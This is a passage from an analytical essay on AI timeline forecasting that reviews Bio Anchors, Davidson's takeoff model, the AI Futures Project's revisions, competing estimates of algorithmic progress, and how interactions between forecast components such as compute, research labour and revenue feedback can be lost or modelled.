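These figures support Alexander's claim that changing one parameter would have brought Cotra's model very close to current expectations. But they depend on the 3.6-fold starting point, and the growth rate in her forecast changed over time. She thought a training run would likely cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion by 2025, so spending alone would more than double every year. After 2025 she expected spending to double only every two years, which lowers the growth of effective compute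 to about 2.5-fold a year. The judgment that she was close on spending therefore applies to the years up to 2025. If companies keep increasing their spending 2.5-fold a year, as they recently have, her spending forecast for later years will be much too low too.

The biological anchors held up better than most critics expected. Alexander thinks the shortest training horizons are ruled out because AI systems can already do many tasks that take people seconds. He also doubts that AGI needs horizons of years, since most long projects can be broken into shorter ones. That leaves a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution. Removing all the other anchors barely changes the result because the very high and very low ones roughly offset each other. Alexander can't tell whether this was good design or luck, and no one will know until somebody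 builds AGI and can say what it required.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander highlighted a problem with the anchors raised by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far the machine-learning systems of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing human inventions with evolved counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons contain no information about algorithms in 2020, and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The objection is serious because the model counts algorithmic gains from 2020 onwards. If the estimate actually fits the algorithms of 2015, and methods were already improving threefold a year, the requirement in 2020 would have been 2.4 orders of magnitude lower. The threshold and the rate of algorithmic progress therefore need the same base year, even though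 they look like separate components, and the anchors don't establish which year that is.

Two critics questioned the algorithmic rate, which was the weak point in Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model's complexity hid its dependence on a few poorly supported numbers, and gave this rate as an example, though he worried more about the price of chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which algorithms improved and prices fell. A range would have been better, but the sources Cotra knew of implied gains of only 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year, so a range taken from them would still have excluded threefold. To include it, she would have had to suspect that both sources were measuring the wrong kind of task.

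Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He expected a new paradigm to arrive before the old one had enough compute, making the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such shift so far. The nearest candidate is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, a technique introduced in 2024, but he considers it too small to explain the error. Others give it more weight, noting that GPT-5 probably used at most ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If they are right, some recent progress came from a source that Bio Anchors has no component for.

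### Davidson's model with newer growth rates

Alexander's figures for what happened come from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's data into Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in 2025. A detailed 2025 account of such a re-run is almost certainly the report Alexander cites, since it starts from the same model, uses the same data and reaches the same headline date of about 2030. However, several of its other numbers differ from Alexander's in ways that affect the conclusion.

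Crox made two changes. He raised the assumed growth rate of effective compute to about 12-fold a year, and he estimated how much of AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The review attributes the whole move to 2030 to the growth rates. According to the detailed account, the growth rates alone bring the model's forecast only to late 2034. The rest of the move depends on the second change, which Crox calls the more debatable one.

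The other discrepancies are easier to explain. Davidson's median across many simulations was 2043, as Alexander says, while 2040 appears to be the result of a single run with his preferred settings. In that run, effective compute initially grows about 2.5-fold a year, not 3.6-fold, but Davidson's own rates ranged from 2.5-fold to 5-fold at different stages. The difference between 10.7-fold and 12-fold annual growth is too small to matter, since it changes the time needed for a millionfold increase by less than four months. Crox got the final date of late 2028 by applying both changes directly. He also worked out three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, which average about 2030.

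The table also shows why it is hard to tell how much each of two wrong components contributed to a forecast's error. Correcting the growth rates first shortens the forecast by about five years, and then correcting the estimate of current automation shortens it by another six. Correcting the estimate first shortens the forecast by eight years, and the growth rates then account for about three. Reducing the remaining distance saves less time when progress is already fast, so each component's share depends on which one the modeller corrects first.

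The estimate of current automation strongly affects the forecast. Davidson set the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ effective FLOP, based on Cotra's anchors. Crox instead started from existing systems. He supposed that late-2024 systems, trained with roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. The resulting requirement is about 2 × 10³², 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. Crox supports the 2.5% with tests comparing AI systems with human researchers on short tasks and with interviews with people in the field. He considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His conservative scenario, which assumes 1% automation now and a wider gap to full automation, raises the requirement to 10³⁵.

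The growth rates have firmer support, but Crox still had to choose how to fit them into the model. To reproduce the observed threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, he kept Davidson's return of 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research inputs and set the inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He could have matched the same gain with slower input growth and a higher return, but the higher return would make AI's own research contribution more powerful later. Disputes over how to measure algorithmic progress also make the threefold figure less certain.

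Crox had seen the data for 2020 to 2025, so the model's fit to those years does not count as a forecasting success. His scenarios also include some newer predictions. The central scenario predicted that leading AI companies' revenue would grow 3-fold to 10-fold during 2025, and Epoch AI's data late that year showed growth of around 4-fold. He also assumed that the data centres for training the best systems of 2027 would cost about $10 billion, but later agreed with a reader that they would probably cost more. It is also hard to decide which spending to count. GPT-4.5's $400 million is a small part of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, so a forecaster can be right about training runs and far too low on total compute spending.

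### How the AI 2027 forecasters revised theirs

The AI Futures Project has examined its own forecast in a similar way. Its December 2025 model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled the automation of research.

Bio Anchors failed mainly because of one number that later data could correct. The flaw in the *AI 2027* model was in how it connected its components, so even perfect measurements of the inputs would not have fixed most of it. Asking a separate specialist for each input would not have revealed the flaw either, because none of them would have been responsible for the connections. The forecasters found it by rebuilding the model themselves.

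Eli Lifland had partly allowed for such errors. The old model gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes that he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. He again adds time for unknown mistakes in the new model, though less than before, because the group has tested it more thoroughly. This is a holistic correction to a modular forecast, and the later revision supported it. But Lifland is comparing two forecasts of an event that hasn't happened, so the correction isn't a confirmed success. The revised model's date, in the early 2030s, is no better established than today's consensus about AGI.

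### Choosing inputs to suit a date

A modeller who can choose from a range of plausible values for each input may settle on those that lead to a date she finds acceptable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that this happened with Bio Anchors. The commenter thinks a date much earlier than 2050 would have seemed outlandish in 2020, so if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other number to keep the conclusion respectable. The commenter attributes this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deliberate deception.

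The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the change largely to thinking more and talking with people, and less to events in the world. But that was before ChatGPT, when opinion had moved much less than it has since.

A reply in the same discussion argues that Cotra had little freedom to adjust the parameter that mattered, because there was only one real study of algorithmic progress to go by. This slightly overstates the case, since she also knew of an older paper. But without her downward adjustment to the study's figure, crossing the six orders of magnitude would have taken 8.9 years instead of 10.8, so her discretion over this parameter explains less than two years of the five-year difference between the time implied by her rates and the time implied by the corrected ones.

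The commenter makes the better argument, replying that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five reasons for an earlier date, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. This shows that a reasonable person could have built the same model in 2020 and published 2040, though not that Cotra aimed for 2050. The commenter also concedes that the suspicion is very hard to disprove. Critics can usually find a motive for a date in either direction. Another participant, for example, had long assumed that forecasters favour early dates because they want to live to see AGI.

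Later cases provide some evidence against the suspicion that forecasters choose inputs to produce a date they already prefer. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that the AI Futures Project's new model clashed with his intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away, and that he moved his forecast later mostly because of the model. If he had been fitting inputs to a preferred date, he would have adjusted the model instead. Lifland publishes the model's output next to his own forecast and lists the reasons for the difference, so readers can see where he overrode the model with his own judgement.

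The tournament offers stronger protection against adjusting inputs to fit an expected answer, though its organisers did not design it for that. The superforecasters answered questions about chip prices and training costs without knowing that their answers would later go into Cotra's model, and they had no control over the result, so the gap between 35% and 13% remained visible. A single author who got 35% from her model but believed 13% could have revised a few inputs until the two agreed, perhaps sincerely, and no reader would have known. An organiser can prevent this by collecting and publishing the component forecasts before anyone runs the model. The modeller still chooses the structure, and in the tournament that choice made a difference of 18 percentage points.

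### Dates that nobody can score yet

Forecasters have been using the computing power of the brain to estimate when AGI will arrive for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what most people said at the time. But only the 2010 date has passed, and that prediction was wrong. The others look good because they resemble current forecasts, which partly derive from the same method.

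The aggressive scenario in Crox's re-run, with full automation by the end of 2026, will be among the first forecasts to resolve, and it would need extraordinary progress over a few months to come true. Most of the others will take longer. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will score its next set of tournament questions, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%. If he has affirmed it, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the result will be little evidence for either group, since they gave that outcome 99% and 91%.

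The timeline models have the same asymmetry. Bio Anchors gives an 8% chance that somebody could afford a transformative model by 2030, and Epoch AI's published run of the Direct Approach gives 57%. If we ignore the differences in what they measure, the arrival of such a model by then would favour the Direct Approach by a factor of seven. Its absence would favour Bio Anchors by a factor of only about two, even though Bio Anchors' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was already badly wrong.

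## Which interactions between components get lost, and when does that matter?

A forecast can be wrong about how its components affect one another even if each component is accurate. These interactions are easy to lose when separate people estimate the components.

Losing the interactions between components does harm mostly when the future doesn't resemble the past. Compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily for years, so a trend line for either one already includes whatever the other contributed. A forecaster who extends both lines therefore accounts for the interaction without modeling it. Her forecast goes wrong when one trend changes and she doesn't adjust the other.

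### What a rate of algorithmic progress measures

The six-year example assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found roughly that rate by comparing hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk group MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has the highest headline figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter piece, collects several others. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold a year but admits that his guess could easily change. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the improvements they could identify and got 2.1-fold a year.

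The last column of the table puts each rate into the example, with compute still growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Source | Gain per year | What it covers | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Identified changes to pre-training, 2012–2023 | 7.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | All pre-training gains, 2012–2023 | 6.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Mostly pre-training, from many benchmarks | 4.6 |
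| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training | 3.9 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Catching up with existing systems | 3.5 |
| MIRI, headline | 60-fold | Catching up with existing systems | 2.6 |

Some of the spread is statistical noise, but the estimates also cover different things. The lower figures leave out most of what developers do after pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing system falls. Part of that fall can come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the training compute, but developers had to train the teacher first. Distillation therefore helps other developers catch up much more than it helps anyone build the first system with a new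 ability, which is the system a timeline model is about. A modeller who gets 2.6 years from the 60-fold figure is forecasting that first system with a rate measured on systems that match existing ones.

The same problem can go unnoticed when estimates match. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, compares three well-known estimates of progress, all between three- and fourfold a year. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running a finished model.

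The post also describes how compute and algorithms can overlap. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, and the traffic between them lowers the figure to 40%. Clever programming then brings it back to 60%. The programmers could fairly call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but if the compute panel has already assumed 60% for the new chips, the combined forecast counts the gain twice and gives too early a date.

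These rates also depend on each other because of how researchers calculate them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that algorithmic progress is usually impossible to observe, so researchers estimate it as whatever growth in capability compute doesn't explain. Suppose capability has risen as if effective compute were growing by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. A researcher who believes that compute supplied 0.52 of this attributes the other 0.48 to algorithms. If the compute panel later raises its figure for the same years to 0.70 and nobody tells the algorithms panel, the modeller adds 0.70 to 0.48 and gets 1.18, which is more than the observed total of 1.0.

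### Gains that grow with compute

A single yearly rate implies that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models and undoing design improvements one at a time. Most improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so together the improvements cut compute by a factor of about eight, while multiplying the separate savings would give almost 22.

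The researchers then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, used in today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A correction to the balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, again with larger reductions in larger runs. Improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a reduction of about 3,360 times, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same period.

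If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of a few old ideas. In the forum post's simple example, developers adopt Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models for seven years. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the usual method gives algorithmic progress of 39% a year, though nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018. The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever larger modern models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

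Gains of this kind end when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until their quality, A, reaches the level of training compute, T. Beyond that, there isn't enough compute to make use of them. In the running example, suppose algorithms are already at that limit and compute growth halves to 0.26 orders of magnitude a year. Usable algorithmic progress then can't exceed 0.26 either, and crossing the gap takes 11.5 years. A modeller who left algorithmic progress at 0.48 would have forecast 8.1 years.

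Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the extreme case, suggesting that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. If chips became scarce, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Some algorithmic progress would then survive a slowdown, though researchers might need time to change direction.

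The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and, as Ho points out, extrapolated the result across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They didn't test better data or later stages of training. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. His 2024 study allowed for methods that scale better and found that they contributed negligibly. However, such observational data can't easily separate the effects of time and compute, because both increased together.

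Most forecasting models leave this interaction out. Gundlach and colleagues name *AI 2027* and GATE as forecasts that assume smooth gains at any level of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimate, but notes that if the assumption is dropped, the gains available at a fixed compute budget could be much larger for big developers than for small ones. Leaving the interaction out makes little difference while compute follows its past trend. It makes forecasts too early after compute growth slows, and forecasts for a developer with few chips are too early from the start.

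### Experiments need chips

Compute also affects algorithms because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Many ideas work in a small test but fail in a large one, so a laboratory short of chips will learn more slowly which ones are worth keeping.

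*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* expresses this with the same kind of research equation as Davidson's simulation. Its main version leaves out human researchers. An appendix adds them, and the long-run growth rate becomes:

Growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of experiment compute + α × growth of research labour]

Here λ is the return to research effort, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. In the running example, suppose labour and compute have both been growing at 0.52 orders of magnitude a year and have together produced algorithmic growth of 0.48. Now suppose compute growth halves while laboratories keep hiring as before.

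| Weight of labour (α) | Algorithmic growth | Total growth | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments need no chips) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 9.7 |
| 0 (only chips matter) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 12 |

Two independent panels produce the top row without realising they have made an assumption about α. If labour and compute matter equally, their forecast is 1.6 years too early. The cause of the shortage also matters, because when investors withdraw their money, hiring slows along with chip purchases, and the answer is 12 years whatever the value of α.

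The paper's main version, which corresponds to the bottom row, shows how the error grows with distance. It combines OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, with METR's time horizons. Tasks that take a person a month, at a 50% success rate, arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate they arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown isn't delayed at all. (The gaps are more informative than the dates, since the forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time that describes 2019 to 2025.)

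The evidence that compute drives algorithmic progress has a gap. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both rose exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, but any two exponential trends are proportional to each other on a logarithmic scale, so the pattern is also consistent with clever people making the same progress without the extra compute. The paper checks part of its theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the methods are the same and only the compute differs, and time horizons rise with compute at a fairly constant rate. This supports the assumption about how compute affects a finished model, but it provides little evidence about how compute affects research.

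Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the second effect directly by estimating how easily laboratories can substitute research labour for compute. Their baseline model implies that the two are strong substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, uses the same limited data but implies that labour and compute are almost impossible to substitute, so more researchers would achieve little without more chips. We can't yet tell from these data whether the top or the bottom of the table is right.

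The AI Futures Model and Kwa's smaller version include compute for experiments. Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach do not, and GATE treats software research as something money buys, without separating spending on chips from spending on salaries. Leaving out the effect of experiment compute on software research makes a forecast too early when compute growth slows and too late when it speeds up.

### AI that speeds up AI research

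Davidson, Kwa and the AI Futures Project all built their models around AI's contribution to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong that contribution has to be before progress accelerates with no further growth in chips or staff. They multiply three responses:

Strength of the loop = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. Below 1, the gains shrink and the acceleration fades.

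They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They put both at about threefold a year, which makes the return 1. They measure the effect of algorithms on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and get 6.5. The remaining response, that of research productivity to capability, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

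The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company, who had little or no measurable benefit from AI at the start, later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they think the effect is growing.

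A loop weaker than 1 still matters. If these values held, a lasting increase in outside research effort would eventually raise algorithmic growth by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as much as it would without the loop. Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach leave the loop out, which on its own makes their dates too late. GATE includes it only by having a richer world spend more on research. Adding the loop to an observed trend could count AI's help twice, because recent growth may already include it. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this by using a rate of algorithmic progress from before the rise of coding agents.

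The calculation also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress from the first table. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If the threefold rate is right but half of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from using old methods in larger training runs, research effort accounts for only half as much progress, and the threshold rises from 15% to 31%. Separate panels on algorithmic progress and the productivity of AI researchers could each answer carefully without noticing that their answers together determine whether the model predicts a self-sustaining acceleration.

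Even a strong feedback loop may not last. If training consists of two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, making that one free would only double total efficiency. In METR's experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human experts kept finding more. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work. A modeller who passes a single "capability" number from the research module to the economic module would then forecast an economic boom too early.

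Two other papers from autumn 2026 are relevant to what separate estimates can miss. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, so a smooth trend is weak evidence against self-amplification. It also finds that laboratories which share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them is individually, which a specialist who studied one company at a time would overlook. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Its conditions for an explosion therefore cover only labour, and a forecaster who uses them needs to account for compute separately.

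### Revenue that pays for compute

Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which are used to build better AI. GATE models this loop for the whole economy, and Davidson's simulation includes a version of it. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model treat compute growth as an external input, so AI can transform research in them without changing spending on data centres.

The link changes the effect of news about other components. Suppose half of compute growth in the running example comes from a fixed source and the other half rises and falls with overall progress (the split is invented):

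Growth of compute = 0.26 + 0.26 × total growth

With algorithms growing by 0.48, total growth is 1.0 and the gap still closes in six years. If the algorithms panel then lowers its forecast to 0.30, the gap closes in 7.3 years when the modules are independent. With the loop, slower progress also brings in less money, so compute growth falls from 0.52 to 0.46 and the gap takes 7.9 years to close. The loop also amplifies the effect of good news, so a forecast that leaves it out changes too little after a surprise in either direction.

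It is unclear how strongly AI companies' revenue currently drives their spending. Cunningham and colleagues report that this revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment still pays for most of the spending, and investors' expectations can change faster than sales. The loop through the wider economy looks even weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Including these economic loops would require estimates of five further responses, which Cunningham and colleagues list but leave out of their own calculation. Leaving them out is defensible for a forecast of the next year or two, since data centres take time to build. It is much less defensible for a forecast that runs to 2040, by which time the growth of compute may depend on whether AI has made the economy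 large enough to pay for it.

### Shocks that hit several components at once

Some events change several components at once, even though none of those components affects the others. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects worth $85 billion fell through over three years. A cancelled data centre means less compute for training, fewer experiments and fewer customers served. A government that restricts new models, or a company that stops training after a safety incident, can reduce all three.

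Suppose the compute panel and the algorithms panel each see a 20% chance of an event that stops progress in their component for a year. If the modeller treats these as independent events, there is a 4% chance that both components stop and the gap closes a full year late, and a 32% chance that only one stops, which delays it by about half a year. If both panels have the same event in mind, the chance of a full year's delay is 20%. The average delay is 0.2 years either way, but a modeller who treats a shared event as two independent ones underestimates the chance of a full year's delay by a factor of five.

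None of the models handles correlated inputs well. According to METR's description, Kwa's model draws its starting assumptions independently. The share of research that AI had automated and the speed of software progress, both as of January 2026, are separate inputs, although more automation would be one reason for faster progress. The growth paths for labour and compute are fixed, so no simulation includes a year in which both grow less than expected. Ignoring shared shocks may not move the central date much, but it makes the range too narrow.

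### Keeping a doubtful module away from a sound one

A single model that connects everything could preserve these interactions, but it can also spread errors from one part to another. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, every piece of evidence can change the estimate of every quantity in the model. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, warn that evidence from a badly specified part can then have too much influence on sound parts.

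Modular Bayesian inference prevents this by restricting which evidence can change each estimate. In a model with two modules, the first uses data Z and the second uses data Y. A quantity φ appears in both modules, and a quantity θ appears only in the second.

Full analysis: p(φ, θ | Z, Y)

Cut analysis: p(φ | Z) × p(θ | φ, Y)

The full analysis uses both datasets, Y and Z, to estimate φ, while the cut analysis uses only Z. The second module then uses that estimate, with its uncertainty, and Y to estimate θ, without revising the estimate of φ.

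Suppose a modeller uses chipmakers' sales records to estimate φ, the growth of compute, at 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, and earlier experiments to estimate θ, the growth of algorithms, at 0.48. A new benchmark study then finds that effective compute has been growing by 1.30. All three figures have a standard deviation of 0.05. The study is wrong because developers had trained their systems on the benchmark questions, but the modeller doesn't know that.

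| | Growth of compute | Growth of algorithms | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the benchmark study | 0.52 | 0.48 | 6.0 |
| Full analysis | 0.62 | 0.58 | 5.0 |
| Cut analysis | 0.52 | 0.63 | 5.2 |

The full analysis attributes the unexpected result equally to compute and algorithms, and concludes that compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year, although good sales records show 3.3-fold. The cut keeps the benchmarks from changing the compute figure. It does not repair the benchmark study, and it makes the algorithms estimate slightly worse than in the full analysis. But others can still use the compute figure, and whoever discovers the fault has to redo only one module. If the benchmarks had been right and the sales records had missed many chips, the cut would have discarded the evidence of the omission.

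*Better together?* (Jacob and colleagues, 2017) suggests choosing between the full and cut analyses by how well each predicts data. It applies this to an epidemiological study that includes 13 pairs of figures on cancer cases and years of follow-up, where statisticians suspected that the equation for cancer cases was wrong. The two analyses gave estimates that hardly overlapped, so a health authority could have decided differently depending on which it used. The cut analysis predicted the first module's data better but the cancer cases worse. The better analysis can therefore depend on which component the user cares about.

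*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) describes a compromise that lets the doubtful module influence the sound one, but less than full Bayesian analysis would. With half the usual influence, the compute estimate in the example would move to about 0.60. Somebody still has to decide how far to trust the benchmarks. The paper also mentions that cutting has a practical advantage, because the people responsible for the first module don't have to share their data. A laboratory that won't show outsiders its records might still agree to supply a distribution.

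Cutting restricts how information from one module can be used to estimate another, but a change in one component can still affect the next. In a cut model, the algorithms module still takes the growth of compute as an input and can forecast slower progress when chips are scarce. The statistical argument therefore supports estimating the modules separately, but it doesn't support the 8.1-year forecast, which ignores the effect that scarce chips probably have on algorithmic progress.

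### When a link is worth estimating

Including a link helps only if the modeller can estimate it well enough. If α is really 0.5 in the chip shortage example, leaving the link out gives 8.1 years instead of 9.7, an error of 1.6 years. A modeller who includes the link but wrongly concludes that only chips matter gets 12 years, an error of 2.3 years. As a rough rule, a single estimate of a link improves the forecast when its likely error is smaller than the link itself. Whitfill and Wu's opposite results suggest that, for the link between chips and research, the likely error is nearly as large as the link.

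Instead of choosing one value for α, a modeller can draw it at random between 0 and 1, which gives crossing times from 8.1 to 12 years, with an average of 9.8. Setting the link to zero treats its strength as certain when nobody has measured it. Thin data are therefore a reason to widen the forecast. They justify omitting the link only when no plausible value would change the forecast much, either because compute stays on trend or because the milestone is too close for a slowdown to affect it.

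Feedback loops need more caution, because the same error in a link distorts the forecast more when the loop is stronger. The long-run multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − strength). Raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.7, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10, and at 1 the formula breaks down. When a plausible range for the strength includes 1, as Cunningham and colleagues' inputs allow, a joint model can produce almost any date, and more careful work on chip supply won't help. Publishing separate forecasts for a weak loop and a strong one, with the probability of each, would be more honest than reporting their average.

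Separate modules work better when the quality of their evidence varies a lot, or when specialists can't share what they know. A joint model is better for questions about a break with the past, such as the effects of export controls or a collapse in investment, because past trends won't reflect how the components interact after the break. Forecasters can also combine the two approaches by having each panel estimate its component from its own evidence, then using a simulation to pass changes in one component on to the others, with a wide range for every link.

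Better measurements of the links between components may be fairly cheap. A proper experiment would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues consider expensive. They suggest instead asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, chips and researchers are hard to substitute for each other, and a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress even with AI doing much of the research. If doubling the researchers would help nearly as much as doubling both, the independent forecast of 8.1 years is close to right. The managers would be guessing about situations they haven't been in, but modellers currently make these guesses without having worked in the laboratories.
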